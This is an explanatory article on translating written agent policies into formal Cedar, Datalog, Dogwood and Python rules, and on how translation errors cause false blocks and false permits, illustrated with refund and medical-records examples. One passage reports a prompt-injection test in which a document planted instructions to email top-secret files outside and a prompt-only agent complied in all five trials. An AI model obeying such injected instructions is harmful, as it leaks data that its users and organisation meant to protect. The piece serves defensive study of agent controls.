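# Translating written policies into formal rules with language models: coverage and wrongly blocked actions

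## What a written policy, a formal rule and a false block are

Organisations that deploy AI agents mostly write the rules for them in ordinary language, in handbooks, system prompts and compliance documents. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of such a document, the written policy, into a formal language that a machine can check or execute. A large language model now usually does the translating, and produces a formal policy, a set of executable rules meant to express the written one. A separate program, the policy engine, applies these rules to each action the agent attempts. Where the two policies disagree, the engine may allow an action the organisation forbids or block one it permits.

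Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called AgentCore that places a policy engine between agents and their tools. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, as the page stood in April 2026, lists two requirements for a refund tool: only the user John can process refunds, and refunds "are limited to $500 or less". Suppose that an agent working for John tries to refund a customer exactly $500. It issues a tool call, a structured message that names a function and fills in its arguments: here `process_refund`, with `amount` set to 500. The rule that decides the call, in shortened form, is this:

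```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.username == "John" && context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The comparison is strict, so an amount of exactly five hundred does not match the rule, and the engine refuses a refund that the written sentence allows. This is a false block, an action that the written policy allows but the formal policy denies. The opposite error is a false permit, an action that the written policy forbids but the formal policy allows.

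### Enforcement outside the model

A language model only produces output, so it cannot move money or edit a record by itself. As AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains, an orchestrator, the ordinary software around the model, reads that output and runs the tools. Before a tool runs, the policy engine receives the user's identity, the tool's name and the arguments, and returns "allow" or "deny".

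An organisation can also impose the same rules in two more familiar ways. It can put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, or it can run a classifier, a second model trained to flag unsafe text, on the agent's inputs and outputs. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) argue in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that neither method offers a formal guarantee, because both depend on a model reading text correctly. An attacker can sometimes get a model to ignore its system prompt by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will open (a prompt injection), but those instructions don't affect how an engine compares two numbers.

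*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference on a small scale. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary, but the document contained planted instructions to send top-secret files to an outside address. With only a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the files in all five trials. Under each of three sets of formal rules, it never sent them, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials with one small, now old model are weak evidence of how often current agents obey their prompts. The mechanism does not depend on the model, though, because the engine intercepted the email regardless of what the agent believed.

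The engine applies a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. An agent may misread a sentence in its prompt in one conversation out of twenty, but an engine with the wrong comparison in its rule will refuse John's $500 refund every time. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the formal policy represents what the user intended. The engine can also deny only tool calls, and Mondl and colleagues point out that it cannot stop the agent from merely saying something.

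### Cedar

The refund rule is written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts of a rule. The effect is either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope restricts the principal (who is acting), the action and the resource (what the action touches). Optional conditions, in `when` and `unless` clauses, can refer to attributes of the user or the resource and to the context, a record of facts about the request. In AgentCore, AWS turns every tool into a Cedar action and puts the call's arguments in `context.input`, where the refund rule reads the amount.

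A schema defines which kinds of user and resource exist, which attributes they have, and which actions apply to them. Cedar's validator checks rules against the schema before anyone deploys them. If a translator wrote `context.input.refund_total` for a tool whose argument is `amount`, the validator would reject the rule. But it would accept `<` where the policy called for `<=`, because both are valid ways to compare two numbers.

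At run time the engine evaluates the rules against the request and combines the results in a fixed way set out in Cedar's documentation. If any forbid rule matches, the engine denies the request. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, it allows the request. If no rule matches, it denies the request. The order of the rules makes no difference. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a to-do list application in which one rule permits every user to create a list and another forbids interns to do so. An intern's request to create a list matches both rules, so the engine denies it.

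The convention that one matching forbid defeats every permit is called deny-overrides. It makes prohibitions easy to trust, since nobody can accidentally undo one with a broad permit elsewhere, but it also means that a single overly broad forbid can cancel any number of correct permits. AWS's article on the choice of Cedar gives an example in which one rule permits refunds under $100 to "Gold" customers and another forbids refunds under $500 to "Gold" and "Platinum" customers. Together, they leave Gold customers with no refunds at all. A forbid rule with no conditions stops every tool call, and AWS recommends such a rule as an emergency switch. Adding an `unless` clause to a forbid rule narrows the prohibition but doesn't grant permission.

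Cedar's documentation calls a denial implicit when no permit matches and explicit when a forbid matches. Adding or widening a permit fixes a false block caused by an implicit denial, but not one caused by an explicit denial. Cedar also skips any rule that fails to evaluate, so a failed permit can cause a false block and a failed forbid can cause a false permit.

Denial by default is easy to switch off from within the language. One rule does it:

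```
permit (principal, action, resource);
```

This permit has no conditions and doesn't restrict the user, action or resource, so it matches every request. The third outcome, in which nothing matches, can no longer occur, and the engine allows whatever no rule forbids. Mondl and colleagues begin their formal policy for an agent that handles medical records with this rule, named "default_allow", and rely on forbid rules for everything else. Whether a system that uses Cedar allows an action that the written policy never mentions therefore depends on the system's rules.

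### Datalog

Palumbo and colleagues use a different language, Datalog, which comes from database research. A Datalog rule derives a new fact from existing ones. Their rule `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).` denies action `a` if `a` is a call to a protected interface and no approval for it is on record. The engine gathers the facts known at the moment of the call, applies the rules until nothing further follows, and looks for `Deny(a)` and `Allow(a)`. As in Cedar, `Deny(a)` overrides `Allow(a)`. If the engine derives neither, a default chosen by the operator applies. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so this rule blocks an approved call if no one recorded the approval. Datalog also suits rules about history, because a rule can refer to itself. For example, an email can count as tainted if it depends on an untrusted document or on anything else that is tainted,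 however many steps back. Cedar by itself evaluates only the current request and the data supplied with it, but AWS also offers "temporal" rules in AgentCore. Such a rule can, for instance, permit a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent looked up within the past hour.

### The two errors as sets

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe a formal policy by the requests it allows. A request is a combination of principal, action, resource and context, and the schema fixes the set R of all possible requests. The permit set S contains those that the formal policy allows. Two policies that look nothing alike on the page are equivalent if they have the same permit set. Now let I be the set of requests that the written policy allows. Then

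- false blocks = I \ S, the requests in I that are missing from S;
- false permits = S \ I, the requests in S that do not belong to I.

Cedar's decision procedure allows a finer breakdown. Write P for the requests that match at least one permit rule and F for those that match at least one forbid rule. Deny-overrides makes S = P \ F, from which it follows that

I \ S = (I \ P) ∪ (I ∩ F).

The first part consists of legitimate requests that no permit rule matches, and the second of legitimate requests that some forbid rule matches. A catch-all permit sets P equal to R and empties the first part, so every remaining false block comes from a forbid rule. But it can add false permits, because S is now everything outside F. If the translator leaves out a prohibition, the requests it should have blocked are permitted unless another forbid rule matches them.

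An invented example with ten requests shows the arithmetic. The refund policy now has a third requirement, that gift cards are not refundable, and a new forbid rule matches when the item type is "gift card". The shop's database records some gift cards as "e-gift card", so the rule does not match them. Unless the table states otherwise, John makes each request and the item is ordinary merchandise.

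| | Formal policy allows | Formal policy denies |
|---|---|---|
| **Written policy allows** | $40; $120; $499 (3 correct) | $500 for a coat; $500 for a camera (2 false blocks) |
| **Written policy forbids** | $50 for an e-gift card (1 false permit) | $650; $1,200; $30 requested by Maria; $50 for a gift card (4 correct) |

The formal policy denies six of the ten requests, so its block rate, the share of requests it denies rightly or wrongly, is 60%. A perfect translation would have denied five. But the block rate doesn't show how the errors divide between false blocks and false permits. A different formal policy might deny all five legitimate requests along with the $650 refund and allow the other four. Its block rate would also be 60%, with five false blocks and four false permits. Finding the false blocks requires checking each request against the written policy to determine which row it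 belongs to.

Written policies sometimes leave cases open, which makes the boundary of I unclear. Vatsa and colleagues identify the requests that a document clearly allows or clearly denies, and let the formal policy either allow or deny the rest. A request that the document leaves open cannot be counted as either error until someone decides what the organisation meant.

### Coverage and faithfulness

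Evaluations of translated policies often assess requirements rather than requests, since a document has a countable number of requirements but an enormous number of possible requests. Palumbo and colleagues propose two checks, coverage and faithfulness. Coverage is the share of relevant requirements in the written policy that are represented by at least one formal rule. Faithfulness is whether the source text justifies an individual rule. To be useful for catching false blocks, faithfulness must be judged strictly, so that a rule passes only if it means exactly what its source sentence means. Under a looser reading, a reviewer could easily pass `amount < 500` because the source does impose a limit at $500.

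The original refund rule has full coverage because it contains a condition for each of the two requirements, one about John and one about the amount. It still blocks legitimate refunds of $500. Coverage also doesn't measure how bad the error is. If the rule used 5 instead of 500, coverage would still be 100%, but John could no longer refund more than $5.

Checking faithfulness would catch both versions, but it requires comparing the rule with the particular sentence it translates. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* has a nearly identical refund example in which the English condition is that the amount "is less than $500". The Cedar condition is again `context.input.amount < 500`, which is correct for that sentence.

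Checking rules one at a time can also miss errors in how they combine. Vatsa and colleagues stress that rules that each look reasonable can together permit or deny requests in ways no author intended, so correctness depends on the whole set. Under deny-overrides, a permit may translate its sentence exactly but silently have no effect, because a forbid drawn from another page of the document covers the same requests.

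### Why no proof certifies the meaning of a policy

Autoformalisation was used in mathematics and program specification before it was applied to agent policies. Mathematicians translate statements and arguments into languages such as Lean, whose software can check a proof step by step. Computer scientists describe in mathematical terms what a program should do, so that tools can test the program against the description. Both practices stayed limited because writing everything out formally took so much work, and Mondl and colleagues credit large language models with making the translation practical to automate.

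In each of those fields, a proof connects two formal objects. A Lean proof connects a theorem to its premises, and a proof about a verified program connects the code to its specification. People still have to read the formal theorem to judge whether it matches the one in the textbook, and the specification to judge whether it is what the customer wanted. An access policy is itself the specification, so people have to judge all of it by reading. Unless someone already has a correct formal version to compare it with, there is no second formal object for a proof to connect it to.

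Some properties of a policy language, its engine and its rules can be proved. AWS has proved with automated reasoning that Cedar's engine denies by default, lets forbid override permit and gives the same answer in any order of evaluation, and Cutler and colleagues checked such properties of the language in Lean. Other tools can prove that a rule matches nothing or everything. Mondl and colleagues call their translated policies "formally verified", but their deterministic checks cover only syntax, agreement with the schema, contradictions and empty rules. The rule `amount < 500` passes all of these checks. A language model judges whether the rules match the text. Palumbo and colleagues state that the translation carries no formal guarantee.

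Vatsa and colleagues compare such errors with memory bugs in software. A program that writes past the end of its memory can crash, and the crash is evidence of a fault even if nobody wrote down what the program was meant to do. A wrong access decision gives no such evidence, so the refusal of John's $500 refund looks the same in the engine's log as the refusal of his $650 one.

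## How a language model turns a policy document into rules

Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera built a pipeline that takes the agent's system prompt and tool definitions, along with the organisation's policy documents. The tool definitions follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server lists each tool's name, purpose and arguments. A program derives a Cedar schema from these definitions, and a language model drafts rules in the schema's vocabulary. Two checking stages, a "hard critic" and a "soft critic", then return faulty drafts to the model with comments.

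They tried the pipeline on a synthetic policy for an agent that works with electronic medical records. Another research group had drafted the policy with GPT-5.2 as test material. Under section 3.4, the agent must "retrieve only what's needed". A clinician would understand this instruction, but it contains no specific value that an engine could compare.

### The schema

One of the agent's tools, `get_observation`, fetches measurements and laboratory results, and its `_count` argument sets how many records to return. The schema declares `_count` as a whole number but does not specify a maximum. With this declaration, a rule for section 3.4 can refer to `_count`, and Cedar's validator can reject a draft that compares it with text.

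The validator can check rules only against what the schema declares. The schema that Mondl and colleagues publish declares only one argument, `_count`, for the retrieval tools. Most of the rules drawn from the policy text instead use a generic action, for which the schema declares the tool's name as text and all its arguments as a single string. Some of these rules search the string for a pattern such as `"patient_id":null`. The validator confirms that the field is a string but cannot tell whether the pattern names a real argument, so it doesn't catch a misspelled argument name.

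### The draft and the hard critic

Gemini 3 Pro receives the schema and the original texts and proposes a set of Cedar rules. A rule for section 3.4 needs a tool, an argument and a threshold, but the sentence in that section specifies none of them.

The hard critic is Cedar's own command-line software. It parses the draft, validates it against the schema and checks for vacuous and contradictory rules. A rule is vacuous if no request can match it, such as a ban on queries for both more than 50 and fewer than 10 records. Rules contradict each other if together they forbid every request, such as a ban on queries for more than 50 records and another on queries for 50 or fewer. When a draft fails, the error messages go back to Gemini 3 Pro, which can retry up to three times.

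The hard critic can find all of these faults without reading the policy. It would accept a rule that forbade queries for more than 5 records, because the rule would parse, use a real argument and match some queries but not others. But that rule would block some legitimate queries in the benchmark, which are typically for 10 records or fewer, according to comments in the published rules. The hard critic would also accept a threshold of 5,000, or a set of rules that omitted section 3.4.

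### The soft critic

Only the soft critic compares the rules with the policy. It consists of two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model than the one that writes the draft. The first call, a "judge", scores the rules against a rubric, and the second is a "verifier". This stage could flag that 5 records is too few for ordinary care, or that a clause has no rule.

The soft critic could also miss either fault, and nothing later in the pipeline would reveal the mistake. Both calls go to the same model, which may well misread a sentence the same way each time. Mondl and colleagues publish neither the rubric nor any measurement of how often the soft critic is right, but they consider the critic essential for avoiding overly strict rules. They report from field testing that people in high-stakes settings tend to write restrictive policies to reduce risk. Developers may switch the protection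 off entirely if the agent can no longer do its work.

The paper doesn't make clear whether the soft critic has to approve the rules. According to its diagram, the loop ends when the rules pass both critics, but according to its text, the loop ends when they reach a quality threshold "as judged in the hard critic step". If the text is right, a rule could go into use despite an objection from the soft critic. Neither critic runs the rules on sample requests.

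### The finished rule

This is the rule for section 3.4, shortened to one of the four retrieval tools that it covers:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ToolCall::get_observation", resource)
when { context.input has _count && context.input._count > 50 };
```

The limit of 50 appears in neither the policy nor the tool definitions. A comment beside the rule describes it as a heuristic boundary between a narrow query and "broad exploration", set well above the benchmark's legitimate queries. Because the limit only approximates the policy clause, the engine will refuse a doctor who might need 60 blood-pressure readings to review a year, but it will let an agent that needs one reading fetch 50.

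The same comment mentions an earlier version of the rule, which searched the argument string for particular values and so missed queries for 75 or 1,000 records. Other comments describe similar revisions. The paper's account of the loop doesn't explain who or what made these revisions, so the published rules may not be the output of a single automatic run.

Some of the published rules come from the program code of an existing tool server, not from the policy. Mondl and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 transcribe constraints from this code to make a comparison with earlier work fair. Each rule has an annotation citing the policy section or line of code it came from, so readers can separate the two groups.

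### Clauses that no rule expresses

The engine can block only tool calls, so the published rules omit the four of the policy's eight sections that cover how the agent presents itself, frames its clinical reasoning, narrates its work and refuses misuse. For the same reason, they omit individual clauses from the other sections, including bans on pasting whole records into a reply and on claiming without verification that an action succeeded. A classifier could read the reply and estimate whether it complies, but Mondl and colleagues did not include one in the system.

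Other clauses do concern tool calls but depend on something the call doesn't contain. Section 5.3 forbids the agent from filling in details the user left out. A medication order shows the dose, but it doesn't show whether the doctor stated the dose or the agent guessed it. Section 6.1, which tells the agent to use tools only as needed, has the same problem, because a call doesn't show whether the lookup was necessary.

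Sometimes the translation keeps only part of a clause. Section 3.1 restricts patient data to use in patient care. The retrieval tools happen to have a `purpose` argument, and the Cedar rule forbids any call that includes this argument with a value other than "patient care". But the agent fills in the argument itself, so the rule checks only the purpose the agent declares.

AWS has published a list of sentences that its own translator sets aside, for Dogwood, a newer policy language that extends the approach to rules about sequences and limits. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives four reasons for leaving a sentence untranslated:

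- It isn't about an action, such as a duty to exercise sound professional judgement.
- It asks the engine to change something, such as redacting a Social Security number, when an engine can only allow or deny.
- It needs a concept that the language lacks. Dogwood has no days of the week and no holiday calendar, so it can't stop wire transfers at weekends.
- It reaches beyond what the engine can see, such as a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions, when the engine sees one session at a time.

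AWS filters these sentences out before translation because translating them may produce a rule that passes validation but enforces the wrong thing. Leaving a sentence out can still cause errors. The medical-records policy has a catch-all permit, so a missing prohibition allows actions that should be blocked. Dogwood denies by default, so a missing permission blocks actions that should be allowed.

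### Session state

Section 5.12 of the medical-records policy requires the user to confirm a review of the patient's allergies before the agent orders medication. The order itself contains no trace of that confirmation, and Cedar keeps no memory between requests. Mondl and colleagues therefore run a separate program that reads the trajectory so far (the recorded messages, tool calls and results) and passes a summary to Cedar with each request. The summary is a set of fields, mostly true or false, called the session context. In shortened form, the rule is:

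```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PreToolUse", resource)
when { context.tool == "post_medication_request" }
unless { context has session &&
         context.session.user_confirmed_allergy_check };
```

The program sets `user_confirmed_allergy_check` to true when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "reviewed", "none" and "nkda" (short for "no known drug allergies"). If a doctor confirms the review in words that the pattern doesn't include, the engine refuses the order, even though the Cedar rule is a fair translation of the clause. The hard critic can check that the field exists and holds a true or false value, but it doesn't examine the program that sets it.

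Other fields record whether the last tool call failed, whether the current call concerns a different patient from the first one in the session, and whether a new entry repeats an earlier one. Preprocessing also handles nested data. A medication order can contain a list of drug codes, but Cedar cannot pick the first item from a set, so the program copies the first code's coding system into a plain field for the rule to read. None of this logic comes from the tool definitions, and Mondl and colleagues do not say whether a person or a model wrote it.

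A rule's wording also determines what happens when the session context is missing. Sections 2.4 and 5.1 both concern confirmation before the agent writes to a record, and their rules both check the field `pending_write_confirmed`. The rule for 5.1 blocks a write unless the field is true, so it blocks every write when the field is missing. The rule for 2.4 blocks a write only if the field is present and false, so when the field is missing it blocks none.

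### Guard code for each tool

A general-purpose programming language avoids many of Cedar's limits. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) translates policies into Python functions called ToolGuards, which run just before the corresponding tool. A guard can look up a booking in the database, so it doesn't need a prepared summary of that booking. The paper uses the airline policy from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers.

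One passage of that policy lets customers cancel a reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers need travel insurance. The agent must always get explicit confirmation first. A language model called the "mapper" splits the passage into separate requirements and assigns them all to the tool `cancel_reservation`. For each requirement, it records the supporting text and invents example requests that comply with the policy or violate it. A compliant request might come from a customer with insurance who wants to cancel a basic economy flight for a reason the insurance covers.

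A second model writes the guard by filling in a code skeleton that a program generates from the tool definitions. It also turns the mapper's examples into tests. If a type checker finds an error or a test fails, the model rewrites the guard until everything passes or it runs out of attempts. The IBM system therefore tests the translated rule on cases that the policy should allow as well as cases that it should forbid, a check that the Cedar pipeline lacks.

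Zwerdling and colleagues measured the two stages separately. For the mapper, they marked by hand which passages applied to each of the 14 tools. GPT-4o found 77% of these passages, and 88% of the passages it selected were correct. When the researchers added irrelevant policy text to the document, a combined score of the two measures (F1) fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. For the guards, they wrote 61 tests. GPT-4.1's guards passed an average of 82% when built from the hand-made mapping and 75% when built from GPT-4o's. Tests of permitted actions failed more often than tests of forbidden ones, which the researchers attribute to invented code that stopped guards from running to completion. These models are now old, and newer ones may well score higher.

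The generated tests can miss errors because they come from a model's interpretation of the policy. If the mapper interprets "within 24 hours of booking" as within 24 hours before departure, it will write examples to match, and a guard with the same error will pass them.

It is also unclear whether the guards can enforce the confirmation requirement. Zwerdling and colleagues state that a guard has access to the conversation history. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports that the automatically generated guards have no such access and concludes that they cannot check whether the agent followed a required procedure.

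*VeriGuard* (2025) also generates policy code, which a program verifies against a formal contract before use. At run time, though, a language model extracts the code's arguments from the agent's data. If the model extracts the wrong value, the verified code can still return the wrong answer.

### Choosing the vocabulary first

When a model translates each sentence separately, it may use different names for the same idea. One rule might refer to an "authorised caller" and another to a "permitted sender", and a program would treat the two as different unless told otherwise. In *Doc2Spec*, Xia, He and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by having the model work out a grammar for the whole document before it translates any rule. They work with programming documentation, whose rules tell developers how to use or build a software library.

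The system first finds the functions in the document and the sentences that constrain them. It then goes through these sentences one at a time and lists the kinds of object they mention and the properties of those objects, adding a new name only when the existing ones cannot express the sentence. For example, a sentence in the documentation for the programming language Rust requires a block of memory to have come from the allocator that is about to free it. From this the model derives a property called `AllocatedByAllocator`, which relates a pointer to an allocator. The names fill the gaps in a fixed template, in which every rule checks one property and may have an "if" condition. Finally, the model translates each sentence using only the resulting grammar, and a parser rejects anything that doesn't conform.

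Xia and colleagues tested the method on seven documents with a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and compared it with the same system without a grammar. With the grammar, the share of rules that correctly expressed their source rose from 44% to 71%, and the share of the documents' rules that the system captured rose from 63% to 74%. They also used the rules for three of the documents to look for violations in 40 smart contracts (programs that manage digital assets on a blockchain). The rules translated without a grammar raised 343 false alarms, those translated with one raised 51, and an older tool with a grammar written by experts raised one. These false alarms are the study's closest equivalent to wrongly blocked actions, since each one flags a violation that the code doesn't contain.

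The induced grammar leaves some conditions undefined. One smart-contract standard requires a transfer to fail unless the account holder has authorised the sender "via some mechanism". The system represents this with a placeholder called `AuthorizationCondition`, which someone has to define for each contract. The template also cannot express rules about time or order, so it could not represent the allergy check without a field like the one in the session context.

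*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) has people write the vocabulary instead. The list for three customer-service domains contains 34 conditions, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`, each with code to evaluate it. For each clause, the model only chooses a condition and the tools to which it applies. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the choices that win a majority. The chosen condition also determines whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition, so the model doesn't decide that. Earlier, when the model could write rules freely, it sometimes reversed them and blocked the permitted case.

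A fixed vocabulary makes further checks possible. Because a table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, a simple program can detect a rule that requires a login before the agent may use the login tool. Of the 79 draft rules for the airline domain, 29 had structural defects like this, as did 7 of the 53 for the retail domain, although all of them named real tools. However, a person must prepare the vocabulary for every new domain. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their static checks cannot establish that a condition means the same as the policy clause.

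### AgentCore and Dogwood

AWS sells automatic translation as part of AgentCore, and the service became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A user describes a rule in English, and a model translates it into Cedar using the tool names and arguments of the user's existing gateway. AWS says the service then validates the candidate rules against the tool schema and uses automated reasoning to look for rules with suspicious effects. The results are drafts that the service deletes after seven days, so someone has to review them and turn them into policies before then (AWS, *StartPolicyGeneration*).

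Much of AWS's guidance covers how to word the policy in English. A sentence should state who may act, which tool they may use and under what conditions. "Allow processing refunds under $500" is incomplete because it names no user. "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" needs a figure, and "A or B and C" needs brackets. An author who follows this advice does some of the formalising in advance. For example, they would have to replace "retrieve only what's needed" with a specific limit, such as 50.

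The translator for Dogwood accepts whole documents and, according to AWS, processes them in four steps. A model first splits the document into atomic rules, because one numbered clause often contains several obligations. The service then sets aside the rules that Dogwood can't express. The model translates the rest, and Dogwood's compiler checks that each result parses and uses only names from the schema. Rejected drafts go back to the model with the error messages for a limited number of rounds. The user receives each accepted rule beside its English source, and a list of the sentences that the service set aside. AWS leaves it to the document's owner to judge whether each rule means what its author intended.

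Dogwood can express many of the rules for which Mondl and colleagues needed a separate program. A bank's policy might require a supervisor to approve a refund of more than $500 within the preceding 30 minutes. The translation, slightly shortened, is:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m Action::"request_approval"::response{
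    input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id, output.approved: true } };
```

The `unless` clause searches the session's history for a successful approval of the same charge. It can find one because the approval was made through a tool, and the history contains only events from tool calls. If a doctor confirms an allergy review in conversation, the history has no record of it. To enforce the allergy review requirement in Dogwood, the hospital would need a tool that records the confirmation.

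Dogwood rules can also call a classifier on text in a tool's arguments. One of AWS's examples rejects a dispute filing if the classifier's confidence that the description contains a Social Security number is at least 0.2. The English policy sentence gives no threshold, so the translator used a default. Calling a classifier makes it possible to enforce some rules about text that formal rules alone could not, but the decision again depends on a model that can be wrong.

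When a policy limits a total, the translator must choose which events to count. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, each tool call can produce a `request` event, a `response` event if it succeeds, and an `error` event if the engine denies the call or the tool fails. Under one sentence in the bank example, a transfer is blocked if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000, but it's unclear whether blocked transfers count towards that total. The translator summed `request` events, which AWS describes as every transfer the agent attempted. AWS calls this the safer reading for a cap.

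Suppose a customer asks to transfer $60,000, the engine blocks it, and the customer then asks to transfer $1,000. If the engine counts the blocked attempt, the total is $61,000 and it blocks the second transfer too, although no money has moved. But according to the documentation for temporal policies, the engine records a `request` event for each "authorized" request, which suggests that blocked attempts might not count. In that case, the second transfer would go through.

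## How translation errors come to block legitimate actions

A forbid rule blocks legitimate actions (false blocks) if it matches too many requests, and allows prohibited actions (false permits) if it matches too few. The reverse is true of permit rules, so the same translation mistake can cause either error. One of AWS's examples is a rule that permits users to update insurance coverage only while the insurance policy is active. If a translator drops that condition, users can also change coverage that has lapsed, which is a false permit. But if a translator drops the condition from a ban on changing coverage while a claim is pending, nobody can change coverage, even when no claim is pending.

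The default decision matters too. The table compares an engine that denies whatever no rule permits with one whose rules include a catch-all permit.

| Error in the translation | Denial by default | Catch-all permit |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid rule missing or too narrow | False permits, where some permit matches | False permits |
| Forbid rule too broad, or without its exception | False blocks | False blocks |
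| Permit rule missing or too narrow | False blocks | No effect |
| Permit rule too broad, or without its condition | False permits | No effect |

The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, gives a minimal example of a missing permit. The only rule permits a search tool, and a user asks the agent to search for quarterly reports and then delete record 42. The engine allows the search but denies the deletion because no rule permits it. If the written policy allowed deletions and the translator overlooked that sentence, the denial would be a false block. If the rules instead included a catch-all permit, the agent would delete the record whether or not the written policy allowed it.

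Two translations can also agree on every case the policy mentions and differ on the rest. AWS shows two ways to keep users from viewing highly sensitive results. The first permits viewing when the sensitivity is low or medium, and the second permits all viewing except when the sensitivity is high. If someone adds a result labeled "unclassified", the engine denies access under the first and allows it under the second.

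Mondl and colleagues' rules for medical records include a catch-all permit, so the rules can wrongly block an action only through a forbid rule. Their system also blocks an action if the policy engine fails. The written policy and the tool server from which Claude Opus 4.7 copied further constraints both come from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), who describe the policy in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Comments beside the Cedar rules quote the policy and explain many of the choices, so readers can see where the rules differ from the policy. The published rules include revisions of unknown authorship, so they illustrate the kinds of error that occur but not how often a model makes them.

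### Lost exceptions

Section 5.6 of the policy deals with entries that look like repeats. It tells the agent to "confirm whether a new entry is intended", so a user who answers yes can have the entry recorded. The Cedar rule, shortened here to one of the three tools it covers, bans such entries outright:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PreToolUse", resource)
when { context.tool == "post_observation" &&
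       context has session &&
       context.session.current_call_is_duplicate };
```

A separate program sets `current_call_is_duplicate`. For a measurement, it compares the type and value with those of earlier entries in the session. If a nurse takes a patient's pulse twice in an hour and gets 72 both times, the engine refuses the second reading, even if the nurse confirms that it is new. For a medication order, the program compares the text that names the drug. A doctor may want a large first dose of an antibiotic followed by smaller daily doses, but the engine refuses the second order if both name the drug in the same words.

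Mondl and colleagues explain the omission in a comment. They tested the rules on recorded conversations, which don't mark a user's answer to the question about duplicates. They would need another field in the session context to honour such an answer. The simplification makes sense for replaying a benchmark, but a hospital that adopted the rule would enforce a ban that its policy doesn't contain.

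Section 6.4 lost its exception for the same reason. The section forbids the agent from retrying a failed write in a way that could create a second record, "unless you can confirm no side effects". For example, a server might reject an order because a field is missing. The policy allows the agent to fill in the field and resubmit the order after checking that the first attempt created no record. But the Cedar rule forbids any write that resembles an earlier failed one, so the engine blocks the corrected order.

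The agent might not even be able to check the record. Under Section 6.3, the agent must stop after a tool error, report the failure and "propose safe next steps". The corresponding rule forbids every tool call while the field `last_tool_error` is true, with no exception for steps the user has approved. The engine would therefore deny a lookup straight after the failed write. If only a successful tool call resets the field, the agent can't use any tool for the rest of the session, because the engine denies every call that could reset it.

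The translation kept other exceptions in the policy. Section 5.9 requires dosing instructions in a medication order unless the user explicitly wants a draft without them. The tool has an argument for explaining why an order has no dosing instructions, and the Cedar rule allows the incomplete order if the agent fills in that argument. Section 5.7 bans backdating unless the user has asked for it, and a field in the session context records whether the user did. In these examples, the translation kept only the exceptions that had a field. If a translator recognizes an exception but has no field for it, it must drop either the exception or the prohibition.

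One rule can also override an exception that another rule preserves. The Cedar rule for section 5.7 compares only dates, so it allows an entry from earlier the same day, and it allows an earlier date if the user asked for one. But the rules from the tool server also require the time on a new entry to be within an hour of the current time, even if the user asks for a different time. If a doctor tells the agent at 10:15 to enter a result with a time of 08:00, the policy and the rule translated from it both allow the entry, but the engine denies it because the one-hour rule matches. Mondl and colleagues note in a comment that the one-hour rule is narrower than the policy.

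### Invented limits

The policy "retrieve only what's needed" gives no number, so the translator had to invent one, a limit of 50 records per query. The tool server has no such limit either. Mondl and colleagues based theirs on the benchmark's typical queries, which is a reason to expect few false blocks on the benchmark, but those queries don't show how many records a kidney specialist reviews before changing a prescription.

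Hong and colleagues handled missing values differently when they wrote their own checks for the same policy by hand. They left ten requirements unenforced because each needed medical knowledge that they lacked but an expert could have supplied, such as the appropriate dosage units for different drugs. Leaving out a prohibition can't cause a false block, but it lets through whatever the prohibition should have stopped. A translator that always produces a number avoids those omissions, but it risks blocking legitimate orders and makes the formal policy look more complete than the knowledge behind it.

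### Proxies for what the policy means

Many rules in the policy depend on facts that a tool call doesn't contain, such as what a user meant. For these, the formal rules check a proxy that is easier to observe. A proxy can be wrongly true or wrongly false, and which error blocks a legitimate action depends on whether the rule requires the proxy to be true or false.

Section 5.5 tells the agent to reflect urgency "only as explicitly specified". According to the comments, an earlier version of the Cedar rule blocked every order with the priority "stat", the medical term for immediately. This contradicted the policy by blocking urgent orders that users had authorised, so it was replaced with a rule that blocks an urgent priority only if the field `user_specified_urgency` is false. A program sets this field to true when the user's messages match a list of expressions such as "rush", "right away",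 "asap" and "life-threatening".

The revision removed most, but not all, of the false blocks that the old rule would have caused. A surgeon who writes "I need the result before she goes into theatre at noon" has stated the urgency explicitly, but the engine refuses the stat order if nothing in the list matches. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a simple search for "urgent" would match "this is not urgent" and allow a stat order that the user didn't want. The allergy check has the same weakness because it also depends on a list of words.

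A proxy can also be stricter than the policy. Before any write, section 2.4 requires the agent to restate the patient's identity with at least "name + DOB and/or MRN" (date of birth and medical record number) and obtain confirmation, so the name and date of birth are enough. But according to the comment beside the Cedar rule, the confirmation field becomes true only if the agent has restated both the record number and the date of birth. If the agent restated only the name and date of birth, the engine would block the write even though the doctor had confirmed the right patient.

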